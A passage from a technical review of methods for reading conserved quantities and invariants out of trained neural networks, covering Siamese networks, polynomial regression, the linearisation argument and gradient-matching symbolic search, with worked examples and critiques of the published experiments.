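- Fields: f ≈ −170.22E₁B₁ − 170.53E₂B₂ − 170.20E₃B₃ + 53.43, or about −170 E·B + 53.

The largest dropped terms were 2.50t, −4.85x and 4.92E₂², each no more than 3% of the main coefficients. None could be an invariant on its own. The time t, for instance, differs between observers. Plotting the bottleneck output against the spacetime interval gave a nearly perfect but nonlinear curve. The orbit network's output followed L but showed no relation to the energy.

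The field formula also depends on which transformations the related pairs contain. E·B is the same for all moving or rotated observers but changes sign in a mirror image, which the paper's appendix nominally allows. If half of the related pairs had contained a mirror image, the network would have needed (E·B)², a polynomial of degree 4. The clean fit at degree 2 therefore suggests that the data contained no mirror images. The fit of the Polyakov loop depended on its data in a similar way.

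### Holding the first invariant fixed

A network with one bottleneck neuron gives one invariant per training run, but electromagnetic fields have two. To find the other, Wetzel and colleagues generated new pairs in which E·B had the same value everywhere. This value could no longer separate related from unrelated pairs, so the network had to find something else or fail. It reached 92% on test data. The regression again jumped at degree 2, to 0.9956, and gave

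f ≈ −216(E₁² + E₂² + E₃² − B₁² − B₂² − B₃²) + 14,

which is a multiple of |E|² − |B|², the other known invariant.

Patel and Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, used the same procedure on 2 × 2 matrices but found their formulas by matching gradients instead of by polynomial regression. A change of basis alters a matrix's four entries but preserves the trace, A₁₁ + A₂₂, and the determinant, A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁. Their network tended to learn the trace rather than the determinant. When all matrices in a training example had the same trace, it learned the determinant.

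The procedure determines a second invariant only up to combinations with the first. If L has the same value in all the data, then E, E + L and E × L separate the orbits equally well, so fitting cannot distinguish them. The procedure also requires control over the data. A simulation can produce a thousand orbits with equal angular momentum, but astronomers can only observe orbits that exist. One could select observations with nearly equal bottleneck outputs, even without a formula for the first invariant, but this would discard most of the data. *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2021) describes such modifications as usually difficult for experimental data.

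### An accuracy of 57%

Wetzel and colleagues also used the procedure to test whether spacetime events have another invariant, by fixing the spacetime interval and training again. The best training run reached an accuracy of 58% on training data and 57% on test data. They took this as a hint that no other invariant exists, but noted that a network too weak to learn an existing one would produce the same result. In theory, no other continuous invariant exists, because suitable Lorentz transformations connect all events with the same interval.

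A Siamese network can fail to find an invariant that exists. When Ha and Jeong trained Siamese networks for comparison, one run reached 99.75% accuracy on test data and the next, under the same conditions, reached 50.03%, although both had an invariant to find. The failed network had memorised its training pairs, so its training accuracy of 100% gave no warning. Low test accuracy from one network, or even several, is therefore weak evidence that there is no invariant.

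An accuracy of 57% is still better than guessing, which would usually give between 49% and 51% on 10,000 test pairs. The network must therefore have picked up some similarity between related observations, though it may not be an exact invariant. For example, a slow observer measures nearly the same t as an observer at rest, so a network can gain a little accuracy by comparing times.

The network could even have missed an invariant. The transformations in the paper's appendix never reverse time, so if an event has a negative s², the sign of t is the same for all observers. If the fixed s² was negative and both signs of t were equally common, a network that compared signs would have classified all the related pairs and half of the unrelated ones correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. Wetzel and colleagues do not report which value of s² they fixed, so it's unclear whether the network failed to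 learn this invariant or there was no such invariant to learn.

### The energy and the missing 1/r

For the orbits, Wetzel and colleagues fixed the angular momentum and generated another 100,000 pairs. The network reached 99% accuracy on training and test data, so it had clearly found another invariant. But the polynomial regression failed. No degree stood out, and no terms dominated at any degree.

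They then plotted the bottleneck output against the remaining known invariants and found that it followed the energy closely. In their units the energy is

E = ½(v_x² + v_y²) − 1/r, with r = √(x² + y²).

The kinetic part is a polynomial of degree 2, but 1/r is not a polynomial of any degree, and it grows without limit near the centre. The network had learned a perfectly ordinary physical quantity that the library of terms could not express. Wetzel and colleagues therefore added 1/r to the inputs by hand and repeated the regression:

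| R² | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.0019 | 0.9145 | 0.9258 | 0.9498 |
| Test data | 0.0069 | 0.9077 | 0.7925 | −0.0359 |

The main terms at degree 2 were

f ≈ −174.57 − 88.28/r + 46.22v_x² + 46.53v_y² + 87.18xv_y − 87.39yv_x,

which is about −175 + 87L + 90E. The angular momentum appears because it is constant in these data, so the regression can add any multiple of it and adjust the constant term to compensate. Wetzel and colleagues knew that they had fixed L and could drop it. Someone who did not know this would report roughly E + L, which is also conserved but mixes two separate laws.

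The fit is worse than the earlier ones, and at higher degrees it is less accurate than simply predicting the mean. With five inputs there are 21 terms at degree 2 and 126 at degree 4. The extra terms probably do more harm because some grow very large near the centre than because there are so many. One of them, 1/r⁴, becomes sixteen times larger when the distance halves, so a few test observations near the centre could greatly lower the score of a formula that works well elsewhere. Whatever the cause, a higher-degree fit this poor is of little use for the usual check of whether the same terms still dominate.

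### How far adding 1/r assumed the answer

Wetzel and colleagues identified the energy by plotting the network's output against a list of known invariants. They added 1/r, the one part of the energy that their library lacked, only after this, so they were verifying a known quantity. If the force had been unknown, they would have had a network with 99% accuracy, a failed regression and no indication of which term was missing.

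The regression still tested the energy, because it could have given the terms any weights. If we scale the formula so that the two kinetic coefficients add up to 1, they are 0.498 and 0.502, and the coefficient of 1/r is −0.95. The textbook values are ½, ½ and −1. However, the regression could not compare 1/r with other functions of distance. A fairer library would have included several others, such as r, 1/r² and ln r. Even then, they might have been hard to tell apart, since these functions have similar shapes over a narrow range of distances.

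A weaker hint can be enough. Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark (2022), in *AI Poincaré 2.0*, also added a variable by hand for this problem, but used r rather than 1/r. Their formula search then had to find the reciprocal, and it recovered the energy. Even without knowing the force law, one can see that the force looks the same in every direction, which is a good reason to include r.

The same difficulty arises wherever someone has to choose the terms. The Lotka–Volterra model of predator and prey populations has an invariant that contains logarithms. *From Data to Laws* (Ray, 2026) recovers it, but with a library of logarithmic terms selected for that system. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) recovers the energy of a pendulum exactly, but it fits to the known energy and uses a library that already contains the cosine of the angle. The paper describes this as a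 check of the procedure, not a discovery.

### Comparing a trajectory with noisy copies of itself

Wetzel and colleagues point out in their 2025 review that the neural methods for finding conserved quantities are similar enough that parts of one can be used in another. Each method searches for a function that is constant along real trajectories and needs some way to exclude functions that are constant everywhere. The Siamese network excludes them by using pairs of unrelated observations.

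Ha and Jeong (2021), in *Discovering invariants via machine learning*, the published version of their work, use noise instead. Their ConservNet is a single network with one output neuron. For each group of observations that share an invariant, the loss is

Var(f(x)) + |Q − Var(f(x + ε))|,

where Var is the variance within the group, ε is random noise and Q is a constant, set to 1. The first term makes the output constant within the group. The second makes it vary once noise has moved the observations off the trajectory, which a constant function can't do.

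ConservNet worked with 2,000 observations, whereas the Siamese networks had at least 100,000 pairs. It was also less sensitive to noise and irrelevant inputs, although this comparison comes from its designers. Like the Siamese network, it finds one invariant at a time. On orbits it found angular momentum first, and found energy only after Ha and Jeong had fixed the angular momentum. In their data, the range of angular momentum was about ten times that of energy, and they suggest that their loss favours the quantity that varies more steeply.

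ConservNet can learn from a single trajectory, which would give a Siamese network no unrelated pairs to train on. Ha and Jeong trained it on 654 measurements of a real double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another). The output stayed nearly constant on the rest of the recording, and maps of it partly resembled the ideal formula for the energy. But a single trajectory has only one energy (apart from friction), so the data don't show how the output should change with energy. Many functions that are constant on this trajectory and vary away from it would satisfy the loss equally well.

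### Counting and separating several invariants

Finding invariants one at a time, with the earlier ones held fixed, requires a stopping criterion, and a failed training run is an unreliable one. *AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2020) instead counts the invariants from the shape of a trajectory. Four numbers describe the state of a planet moving in a plane, and a closed orbit traces a one-dimensional curve in this four-dimensional space. The other three dimensions correspond to three conserved quantities, which are the energy, the angular momentum and the direction in which the ellipse points. To measure the trajectory's dimension, Liu and Tegmark add noise to the states and train a network to pull them back to the trajectory. Conservation laws forbid motion in the directions where the returned points have almost no spread.

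The count was correct for all five test systems, and a separate symbolic regression found formulas for 10 of the 13 conserved quantities. However, the count applies to a trajectory and may not hold for the whole system. A double pendulum conserves only its energy, but when released from about 65° it can move in a repeating loop, for which the method counts three conserved quantities.

*AI Poincaré 2.0* starts from the equations of motion, which specify the direction in which each state moves. A function is conserved if its gradient is perpendicular to this direction everywhere. Liu and colleagues train several networks at once to satisfy this condition, and penalize them when their gradients are not perpendicular to one another. They then count how many of the learned functions are independent. They find formulas for 16 of 20 conserved quantities.

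Zhu, Zhang and Kevrekidis (2023), in *Machine learning independent conservation laws through neural deflation*, object to penalizing gradients that are not at right angles. Independent quantities need gradients that point in different directions, but these are rarely at right angles, so even the correct answer is penalized. Their method trains one network after another and divides each new network's loss by a measure of how far its gradient departs from the earlier ones. If a new network copies an earlier invariant, this divisor is nearly zero and the loss is very large. The search ends when even the best new network has a sharply higher loss. The method does not require data in which an invariant is held fixed.

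For the Toda lattice, a chain of masses with as many independent invariants as masses, the loss jumped at the right point for chains of five to ten masses. In a related chain, the Fermi–Pasta–Ulam–Tsingou system, the method found only one of the two invariants, energy and total momentum. The missing quantity was not complicated, since the momentum is just a sum of the inputs. The original method also requires the equations of motion. *Data-Driven Discovery of Conservation Laws from Trajectories via Neural Deflation* (2024) presents a later version that works from trajectories.

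The Sparse Invariant Detector, described in *Discovering New Interpretable Conservation Laws as Sparse Invariants* (2023), found previously unknown conserved quantities in fluid mechanics and atmospheric chemistry. According to the 2025 review, atmospheric chemists later verified and generalised the one in their field. The method starts with more prior information than a network that compares two observations, because it receives the equations and a list of candidate terms. Finding these quantities therefore did not require reading a formula from a network trained on observations.

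### Constant along the data, but not a law

Bukowski and colleagues show that a network can satisfy a conservation loss without learning the energy. They trained a network to give nearly equal outputs at consecutive moments of a trajectory and different outputs for different trajectories. The squared correlation between the output and the true energy was 0.71 for a projectile, but below 0.001 for a pendulum and for a mass on a spring. The squared correlation rose above 0.99 only when they added a term that matched the output to the known energy at the start of each trajectory.

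The time step may be part of the reason. Each trajectory had 200 steps, so an output that drifted steadily by one unit over the trajectory would change by only 0.005 per step, and the squared change would be 0.000025. A slow drift therefore adds almost nothing to the loss. If a Siamese network compared moments far apart on the same orbit, its loss would include the whole drift.

A function can also be constant on all the available data but not conserved elsewhere. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem about smooth systems whose state is described by d numbers. Such a system has d − 1 independent invariants near every state that is not at rest, even if the system is chaotic. Most of these invariants stop existing as the region around the state grows. Adriazola and colleagues therefore repeat the deflation method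 on larger and larger regions and record where the number of invariants falls.

The state of a damped oscillator, for example, spirals towards rest. In suitable units, its distance r from the rest point shrinks as e^(−γt) while its angle θ increases with time t. The combination θ + (ln r)/γ then stays constant, and a network trained on a small part of the spiral could learn it. But a full turn around the rest point adds 2π to θ and returns to the same state, so over the whole plane the formula gives one state many values. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on this system without restricting it to a small part of the spiral, the conservation loss was close to zero for very weak and very strong damping and highest around γ = 1.

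## The Taylor expansion near the decision boundary

Polynomial regression produces a formula for f = φ(g), but the researcher wants one for g. The fits to the Polyakov loop and the spacetime interval still gave the right formula, and the reason given in the papers is much the same, that φ is close to a straight line near the decision boundary. This argument relies on a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a chosen point by a constant, plus a multiple of the distance from that point, plus a multiple of the distance squared, and so on. Linearisation keeps only the constant and the term in the distance.

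### Parallel gradients and a small output range

Wetzel and Scherzer argue from gradients. The gradient of a function lists how fast the function changes with each input, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. If a network distinguishes two phases by the quantity g, a change in g should always come with a change in the predicted probability. They infer that the two gradients are parallel near the decision boundary. The sigmoid only rescales a gradient, so the gradient of the latent prediction is parallel to them too. Close to the boundary, they conclude,

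latent prediction ≈ w·g + b,

where w and b are constants.

If the gradients are parallel, the latent prediction is locally some function φ of g, but φ need not be linear. For example, the gradient of g³ is 3g² times the gradient of g, so the two are parallel everywhere, but g³ is not a linear function of g. For φ to be linear, its slope φ′(g) must also be constant, and for an unknown φ we can only count on that over a small range of g.

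The 2020 paper by Wetzel and colleagues presents the linearisation more openly as an assumption. They write that one can hope for insightful results if the Taylor expansion of the decision function is "sufficiently accurate at the decision boundary". An appendix adds that, within "a small output range", the bottleneck output becomes h₀ + h₁g, where h₀ and h₁ are constants that the neuron's bias and weight can absorb. The appendix does not say how small the range must be.

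### Expanding the distortion and expanding the quantity

A polynomial fit relies on two separate expansions, which are easy to confuse. One expands the distortion in powers of g around a value g₀, such as the value at the decision boundary:

φ(g) = φ(g₀) + φ′(g₀)(g − g₀) + ½φ″(g₀)(g − g₀)² + …

The squared term is negligible if its ratio to the linear term,

|φ″(g₀)(g − g₀) / 2φ′(g₀)|,

is small for all the data in the fit. If g₀ lies at the centre of an S-shaped φ, then φ″(g₀) is zero and one has to check the cubic term instead.

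The other expansion writes the quantity g as a polynomial in the inputs. It works if g is a polynomial of the chosen degree, or close to one over all the inputs in the fit. It is exact for spins but fails for the 1/r term in a planet's energy. The textbook *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* notes that invariants are much easier to detect when they are polynomials of the inputs.

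Staying near the decision boundary helps with the distortion but does little to make the quantity g easier to express, because inputs with nearly equal values of g can be far apart. For example, the inputs with x₁² + x₂² between 0.9 and 1.1 form a ring on which x₁ takes every value from −1.05 to 1.05. Likewise, planets with nearly equal energies can be at very different distances from the centre, so 1/r remains as hard to express as before.

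Taking a small region of inputs instead would make things worse, because every smooth function is approximately linear close enough to a single point. Around x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example, x₁² + x₂² is approximately 2x₁ − 1. A fit of degree 1 would score almost perfectly there, and the researcher would not learn that x₂ matters.

### A circle and a cube

Suppose the quantity is g = x₁² + x₂², the decision boundary is the circle g = 1, and the network outputs f = φ(g) = g³. At the boundary, φ′ = 3 and φ″ = 6, so the ratio of the squared term to the linear term is |g − 1| in magnitude. When g rises from 1 to 1.1, f rises by 0.331, and the linear term gives 0.3. When g rises from 1 to 2, f rises by 7, but the linear term gives 3.

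How much this matters for a fit depends on the range of the data. If the inputs are spread evenly over the ring or disc in question, the best polynomials can be worked out exactly:

| Range of g | Largest ratio | R², degree 2 | R², degree 4 | Formula at degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 3.01(x₁² + x₂²) − 2.00 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 3.02(x₁² + x₂²) − 1.98 |
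| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0.840 | 0.996 | 3.60(x₁² + x₂²) − 1.60 |

A linear fit can have an R² of 0.99 even when φ is noticeably curved. Between g = 0.8 and g = 1.2, the slope of φ more than doubles, from 1.92 to 4.32, yet the R² is still 0.990. The values of about 0.99 for the Siamese networks therefore don't rule out a considerable bend.

The bend brings in higher terms as soon as the degree allows them. Over the full disc, the best polynomial of degree 4 is

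f ≈ 0.4 − 2.4x₁² − 2.4x₂² + 3x₁⁴ + 6x₁²x₂² + 3x₂⁴.

The coefficients of x₁² and x₂² have changed sign, and the largest coefficient is now that of x₁²x₂², which does not occur in g. At degree 6 the fit is exact, f = x₁⁶ + 3x₁⁴x₂² + 3x₁²x₂⁴ + x₂⁶, and has no x₁² or x₂² terms. The sign change also occurs in the narrowest ring, where the coefficients go from 3.01 at degree 2 to −2.99 at degree 4, so it is not a result of the wide range. A correct formula can therefore fail the usual check of whether the same terms still dominate at a higher degree.

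At degree 2, though, the formula has the right form even over the full disc, where the linearisation is poor. This is partly luck, because g and the data are both symmetric in x₁ and x₂, so any φ would give x₁² and x₂² equal coefficients. With g = x₁² + 2x₂², f = g³ and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the degree-2 fit scores 0.78, and the ratio of the x₂² coefficient to the x₁² coefficient is 2.14 instead of 2. A strong distortion can therefore keep the right terms but change their ratio by several per cent. The coefficient of 1/r in the fitted planetary energy, which was about 5% too small, could be an error of this kind.

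### What clean labels determine

A classifier's training labels cannot rule out φ(g) = g³. If the inputs with g > 1 form one class and all other inputs form the other, then g > 1 and g³ > 1 are the same rule. Clean labels determine the decision boundary, but the output away from it depends on the network and its training.

They may not even guarantee that the output is a function of g. In one of Wetzel's tests, the true rule was x₁x₂/D > 1, where D = (x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)². The search for a formula, which matched gradients rather than outputs, returned x₁x₂ − D. Wetzel thinks the search most likely found a Taylor approximation, with 1 − x in place of 1/(1 + x). A simpler possible explanation is that the network learned the difference and the search recovered it correctly, since x₁x₂/D > 1 and x₁x₂ − D > 0 are the same rule when D is positive, as it is here. The difference is not a function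 of the ratio. With x₁x₂ = 2 and D = 1, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 1, while with x₁x₂ = 4 and D = 2, the ratio is still 2 but the difference is 2.

Clean labels also don't determine the scale of the output. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its latent predictions lowers the cross-entropy further, so no finite output minimizes it. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows how this plays out when the classifier is a weighted sum of its inputs. Under gradient descent, the weights grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million about doubles them. The proportions between the weights converge very slowly to values that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. A different training algorithm,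 such as Adam, can lead to different proportions.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the direction of the weights, rather than their size, as the meaningful result of training on separable classes. *Position* (2026) describes an extension to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. The growing scale does not affect how a bottleneck is read, since nobody interprets the overall factor. However, these theorems concern the boundary and the margin around it, and do not imply that φ is a straight line.

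Overlapping labels give more information. Suppose someone assigns the classes after measuring g with a random error. Inputs near the boundary then sometimes get the wrong label, and the probability of each class changes gradually with g. A well-trained network has to reproduce these probabilities, which depend on g alone, so its output is a function of g wherever both labels occur often enough. The distribution of the measurement error determines the shape of φ. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the latent prediction is exactly linear in g. With a normal distribution, the latent prediction is 1.67, 3.76 and 6.61 at one, two and three standard deviations from the boundary, whereas a straight line with the same slope at the boundary would give 1.60, 3.19 and 4.79.

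Even then, φ depends on the loss function. *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) compares losses by what the ideal network computes from the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is in one class than in the other. With the cross-entropy, the network's odds equal this ratio, so the latent prediction is its logarithm. With the maximum likelihood classifier loss, the output is the ratio itself. For an Ising magnet at one cold and one hot temperature, the logarithm is linear in the energy and the ratio is exponential. A linear fit would therefore suit only the network trained with the cross-entropy, even though both would use the same data and the same quantity.

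### No training data at the boundary

The linearisation is supposed to hold near the decision boundary, but Wetzel and Scherzer left the region around the transition out of the training data for both their Ising and gauge theory networks. As a result, neither network was trained on examples near its decision boundary.

Arnold and Schäfer's formula for the best possible classifier fixes the predictions only for inputs that occur in the training data. If the two classes do not overlap, predictions for all other inputs can take any value. They observe that, in practice, networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the output changes smoothly between the classes, in a way that depends on the network. They also point out that classes that overlap in theory may not overlap in a finite sample, which is likely when the number of possible configurations is very large.

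Wetzel and Scherzer plotted samples from all their temperatures, including those left out of training, and the points still fell close to a line. This supports their formulas for these networks. However, the gradient argument does not imply this result, and another network could interpolate differently. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* likewise warns that the learned decision function can depend strongly on the architecture, training procedure and data.

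### Siamese networks have no single boundary value

For a Siamese network, the phrase "near the decision boundary" has a different meaning. What follows is an inference from the output formula in the 2020 paper, F = sigmoid(w(f(x) − f(x′))² + b), and not a result that the paper states. The probability is one half when

|f(x) − f(x′)| = √(−b/w).

The boundary is therefore a condition on pairs of inputs. With a threshold of 2, a pair with outputs 10 and 12 lies on it, and so does a pair with outputs 100 and 102. An input can belong to a boundary pair whatever its output, so there is no special value g₀ around which to expand φ.

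Wetzel and colleagues fitted f to the inputs over the whole sampled range, which requires φ to be nearly linear over that range. This is a much stronger condition than the one in their appendix. The advantage of a Siamese network is that its labels constrain f throughout the range and not just along one surface, because related pairs occur at every value of g and f must have the same value for both members of a pair. This rules out mistakes such as finding the difference instead of the ratio, but it does not determine φ.

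There is reason to expect φ to bend if the weights limit how far apart the outputs can be. The network then performs best when it spreads the outputs most where the data are dense, because most of the unrelated pairs that are hard to distinguish are there. If most values of g lie near the middle of their range, φ would be steep in the middle and flatter at both ends.

The scores for spacetime events are consistent with such an S-shape. The fit left about one per cent of the variance unexplained at degree 2 and hardly improved at degree 4. The square of the spacetime interval s² is a polynomial of degree 4, so terms of that degree would have removed most of the error caused by a parabola-like bend. An S-shape mainly requires the cube of s², which has degree 6. But small errors in the learned invariant could also explain the last one per cent. For electromagnetic fields, the terms of degree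 4 removed almost half of the remaining error.

Later Siamese networks were often further from linear. Patel and Wetzel plotted bottleneck outputs against the true quantities for a dozen tasks and found mostly nonlinear curves. The trace of a matrix was an exception, as they expected, because it is a sum, which a network can compute without any nonlinear step. Their loss, which differed from the one in the 2020 paper, compares an observation with a related and an unrelated one, and falls to zero once the unrelated one is further away than the related one by a fixed margin. After that, nothing in the loss would straighten φ. They also suspect a publication bias towards linear encodings, since the usual methods fail on nonlinear ones. If they are right, the published successes overstate how often φ is nearly straight.

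### Reducing and detecting the bend

Removing the sigmoid is the easiest improvement for an ordinary classifier, because the sigmoid is a known function. Near zero, it is approximately ½ + z/4, where z is the latent prediction. At z = 1 this approximation gives 0.75 instead of the true 0.731, but at z = 3 it gives an impossible probability of 1.25. Removing the sigmoid does not remove the network's own distortion. For the boundary x₁² + 2x₂² = 1, Wetzel found that the latent prediction was almost linear in x₁² + 2x₂² but still slightly curved. In a Siamese network, the sigmoid comes after the comparison, so the bottleneck output does not contain it.

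One can also restrict the fit to a narrow band of outputs. Because f is a function of g, a band in f is also a band in g, so the researcher can choose it without knowing g. The band should lie around a latent prediction of zero for a classifier but can lie anywhere for a Siamese network. Wetzel uses a much wider band. To avoid regions where the sigmoid is almost flat, he drops inputs with a predicted probability below 0.0001 or above 0.9999, which keeps latent predictions from −9.2 to 9.2.

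Noise matters more in a narrow band. If f is g³ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the degree-2 fit scores 0.84 for g between 0 and 2, 0.95 between 0.65 and 1.35, and 0.75 between 0.9 and 1.1. The narrowest band has the straightest φ but the worst score, because f varies so little within it that the error accounts for a quarter of the variance. It also contains only a tenth of the data.

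Losing range also makes the right formula harder to identify, since different formulas can agree closely over a small range. In some of Patel and Wetzel's tests, the network learned a polynomial approximation of the right expression, and they solved this by sampling from a wider range. In another test, the true energy contained x² + x⁴/2 (after multiplication by 2), and one candidate formula had the exponential of x² instead. Apart from a constant, the two differ by about 1% at x = 0.5 and 15% at x = 1, and at x = 2 the exponential is more than four times as large. The best data for a polynomial fit therefore combine a narrow range of outputs with a wide range of inputs, like the ring around the circle g = 1.

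A plot of the residuals, the differences between f and the fitted formula, can show which of the two expansions has failed. For the cube over the full disc, the residuals of the degree-2 fit are 1.6 at g = 0, −1 at g = 1 and 2.4 at g = 2. Plotted against the fitted formula, they form a single U-shaped curve, which means the formula has the right form and φ is nonlinear. If the formula lacked part of g, inputs with the same fitted value would have different residuals, and the points would scatter. Noise also scatters the points, so it helps to check whether the residuals still depend on particular inputs.

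Comparing degrees is more informative if the researcher also checks whether the new terms are built from powers of the degree-2 formula. In the degree-4 polynomial for the cube, 3x₁⁴ + 6x₁²x₂² + 3x₂⁴ equals 3(x₁² + x₂²)², which is three times the square of the formula found at degree 2. A researcher can test for this pattern by fitting f with powers of that formula alone. For the cube, a constant and the first three powers reproduce f exactly, whereas a general polynomial of degree 6 in two inputs has 28 terms. If the short fit is as accurate as the general one, the additional terms come from φ and the researcher can leave them out of g.

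## Matching gradients instead of outputs

Polynomial regression gives a usable formula only where the distortion φ is close to a straight line, and a fit of high degree can still mix φ into the answer. Wetzel gets around this by fitting the direction in which the output rises, rather than the output itself. If f(x) = φ(g(x)), the chain rule gives

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x).

The distortion affects the gradient only through φ′(g(x)), a single number that multiplies every component of ∇g. This number can change the gradient's length, and it reverses the gradient if φ is decreasing, but it can't otherwise change the direction. Dividing each gradient by its length therefore removes the effect of φ, except for a possible change of sign.

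In the electrical example, a network had learned the power g = xy but its output was f = (xy)³, so a perfect polynomial fit gave the wrong formula. At x = 0.6 and y = 0.8, the gradient of xy is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The gradient of (xy)³ is about (0.553, 0.415), which has length 0.691, and dividing by that length gives (0.8, 0.6) again. Both formulas match the network's normalized gradients equally well, so a search that favours short formulas returns xy.

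### From a trained network to a formula

Wetzel's networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and one output neuron. After training, the procedure has four steps:

1. Remove the sigmoid, so that the output is the latent prediction f.
2. Drop the inputs for which the network's prediction is almost certain.
3. Calculate ∇f at each remaining input and divide it by its length.
4. Search for a formula T whose normalised gradients match those of the network.

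One can also add unlabelled inputs before the second step, because the network supplies a gradient for any input. Wetzel didn't do this in the experiments, but expects it to help when data are scarce.

For the last step, Wetzel modified the search program behind PySR so that it computes each candidate formula's gradient, normalises it and compares it with the network's normalised gradient. The loss is the average squared distance between the two. If the angle between them is θ, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, which is about 0.008 at 5°, 2 at a right angle and 4 when the gradients point in opposite directions. The candidates could have up to 30 nodes and contain the inputs, constants, the four arithmetic operations, sines and exponentials.

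Constants vanish on differentiation, so the search can't distinguish x₁² + 2x₂² from x₁² + 2x₂² − 1, and the classifier's threshold is lost. It is easy to recover, by calculating the formula for the labelled data and finding the value at which the labels change. A researcher who also wants the shape of φ can fit f as a function of g alone. Wetzel's example is a network that has learned

a / (exp(bx₁ + c sin(dx₂)) + 1).

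Gradient matching would find z = x₁ + (c/b) sin(dx₂), and an ordinary search in one variable could then find a/(exp(bz) + 1).

### Six known rules

Wetzel tested the method on six rules with two to six inputs each, using 10,000 data points per rule and 1% noise. The comparison method was direct symbolic classification, which uses the same search program to look for a formula that separates the labelled classes, without a neural network.

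| Experiment | True boundary | Formula from the gradients | Direct classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² = 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² | Found |
| 2 | x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² = 5 | −0.712x₁ + x₂ | Not found |
| 3 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) = 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) | Found |
| 4 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ = 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃, after rescaling | Found |
| 5 | x₁ exp(−½(x₂² + x₃²)) = 1/5 | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) | Not found |
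| 6 | x₁x₂/((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) = 1 | x₁x₂ − (x₃ − x₄)² − (x₅ − x₆)² | Not found |

By Wetzel's count, gradient matching found the exact form of four rules and a very good approximation to the other two, while direct classification found three of the six. For experiment 4, the paper divides the raw result by 0.32 and squares it. Since 1/0.32 is 3.125, the division alone seems to give the formula in the table, so the squaring is probably a mistake.

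Experiment 2 is a less convincing success. The search returned a linear formula, −0.712x₁ + x₂, for a quantity of degree 2. Because the method allows any invertible re-encoding, Wetzel divides the formula by 0.712, squares it, and reports x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², which is close to the true rule. But these steps actually give a cross term of −2.81x₁x₂. The minus sign in the raw formula may be a misprint. For positive inputs, the gradient of the true formula always points between 53° and 56° from the x₁ axis. The gradient of 0.712x₁ + x₂ points at 55°, but with the minus sign it points at 125°.

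Even with a plus sign, the formula would only be a local approximation. If both inputs are positive, the direction of the true gradient varies by just 3°, so the gradients contain little information about the curvature of the rule. They don't favour the squared formula over the straight line, so only someone who knew the answer would have a reason to square it. Squaring is also invertible only if 0.712x₁ + x₂ keeps the same sign.

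The difference found in experiment 6 has the same boundary as the true ratio, as explained earlier, and the gradients show why the search could so easily return it. Write p for x₁x₂ and D for the sum of squares. The gradient of the ratio is

∇(p/D) = (∇p − (p/D)∇D)/D.

On the boundary p equals D, so this is parallel to ∇p − ∇D, the gradient of the difference. The two gradients differ in direction only away from the boundary. Where the ratio is 2, for example, ∇D has twice as much weight in one gradient as in the other.

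Any two formulas with the same boundary have parallel gradients there, as long as neither gradient is zero, because both are perpendicular to the boundary. Gradients on the boundary therefore give no information beyond its position and shape. Only inputs further away can distinguish a ratio from a difference, and clean labels leave the output there largely unconstrained. In an earlier version of the paper, Wetzel called it a central open question why a neuron should still contain the concept far from the boundary, since correctly classified inputs give only a very weak training signal.

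### Why direct classification found fewer rules

Direct classification used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yT(x)), where T is the candidate formula and y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. This loss is zero for every input that the formula places on the correct side by a margin of at least 1, so once a formula is roughly right, most of the data no longer affect the search. Gradient matching provides a target at every input, and each target contains more information than a yes-or-no label because a direction in six dimensions takes five numbers to describe.

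Direct classification also has to find the threshold, which takes two additional nodes, a constant and a subtraction. Wetzel also suggests that neural networks learn better and handle noise better than genetic searches, and that their gradients are therefore nearly noise-free. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. They also used only one search program with one set of settings, so another symbolic classification program might have done better.

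### Two quantities that both solve the task

Wetzel's seventh experiment had two correlated quantities, and either was enough to classify the inputs. Direct symbolic classification returned a formula with only one of them, but the trained network's gradients matched the sum of the two.

Both are valid solutions of the task, and the two methods may have differed because of their penalties. A symbolic search penalizes every node in an expression, so it tends to leave out unnecessary quantities. Wetzel's networks had a penalty on the squares of their weights, which favors using both of two nearly equal quantities. Giving each a weight of ½ works as well as giving one a weight of 1, and it halves the sum of the squared weights.

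The formula from direct classification classified the data correctly, but it was the wrong explanation of the network. Wetzel concludes that replicating a network's output is different from interpreting the network, and considers this a basic flaw of methods that only reproduce outputs.

The problem also affects formulas that researchers fit to a bottleneck output. Suppose a network computes a + b, where a and b depend on different inputs, have equal variance and have a correlation of 0.95. A fit that uses only a reaches an R² of 0.975, so a researcher might well accept it. But if the gradients of a and b are equally long, the gradient of a points 45° away from the gradient of a + b. The gradient loss is then 0.59, as high as for a clearly wrong formula.

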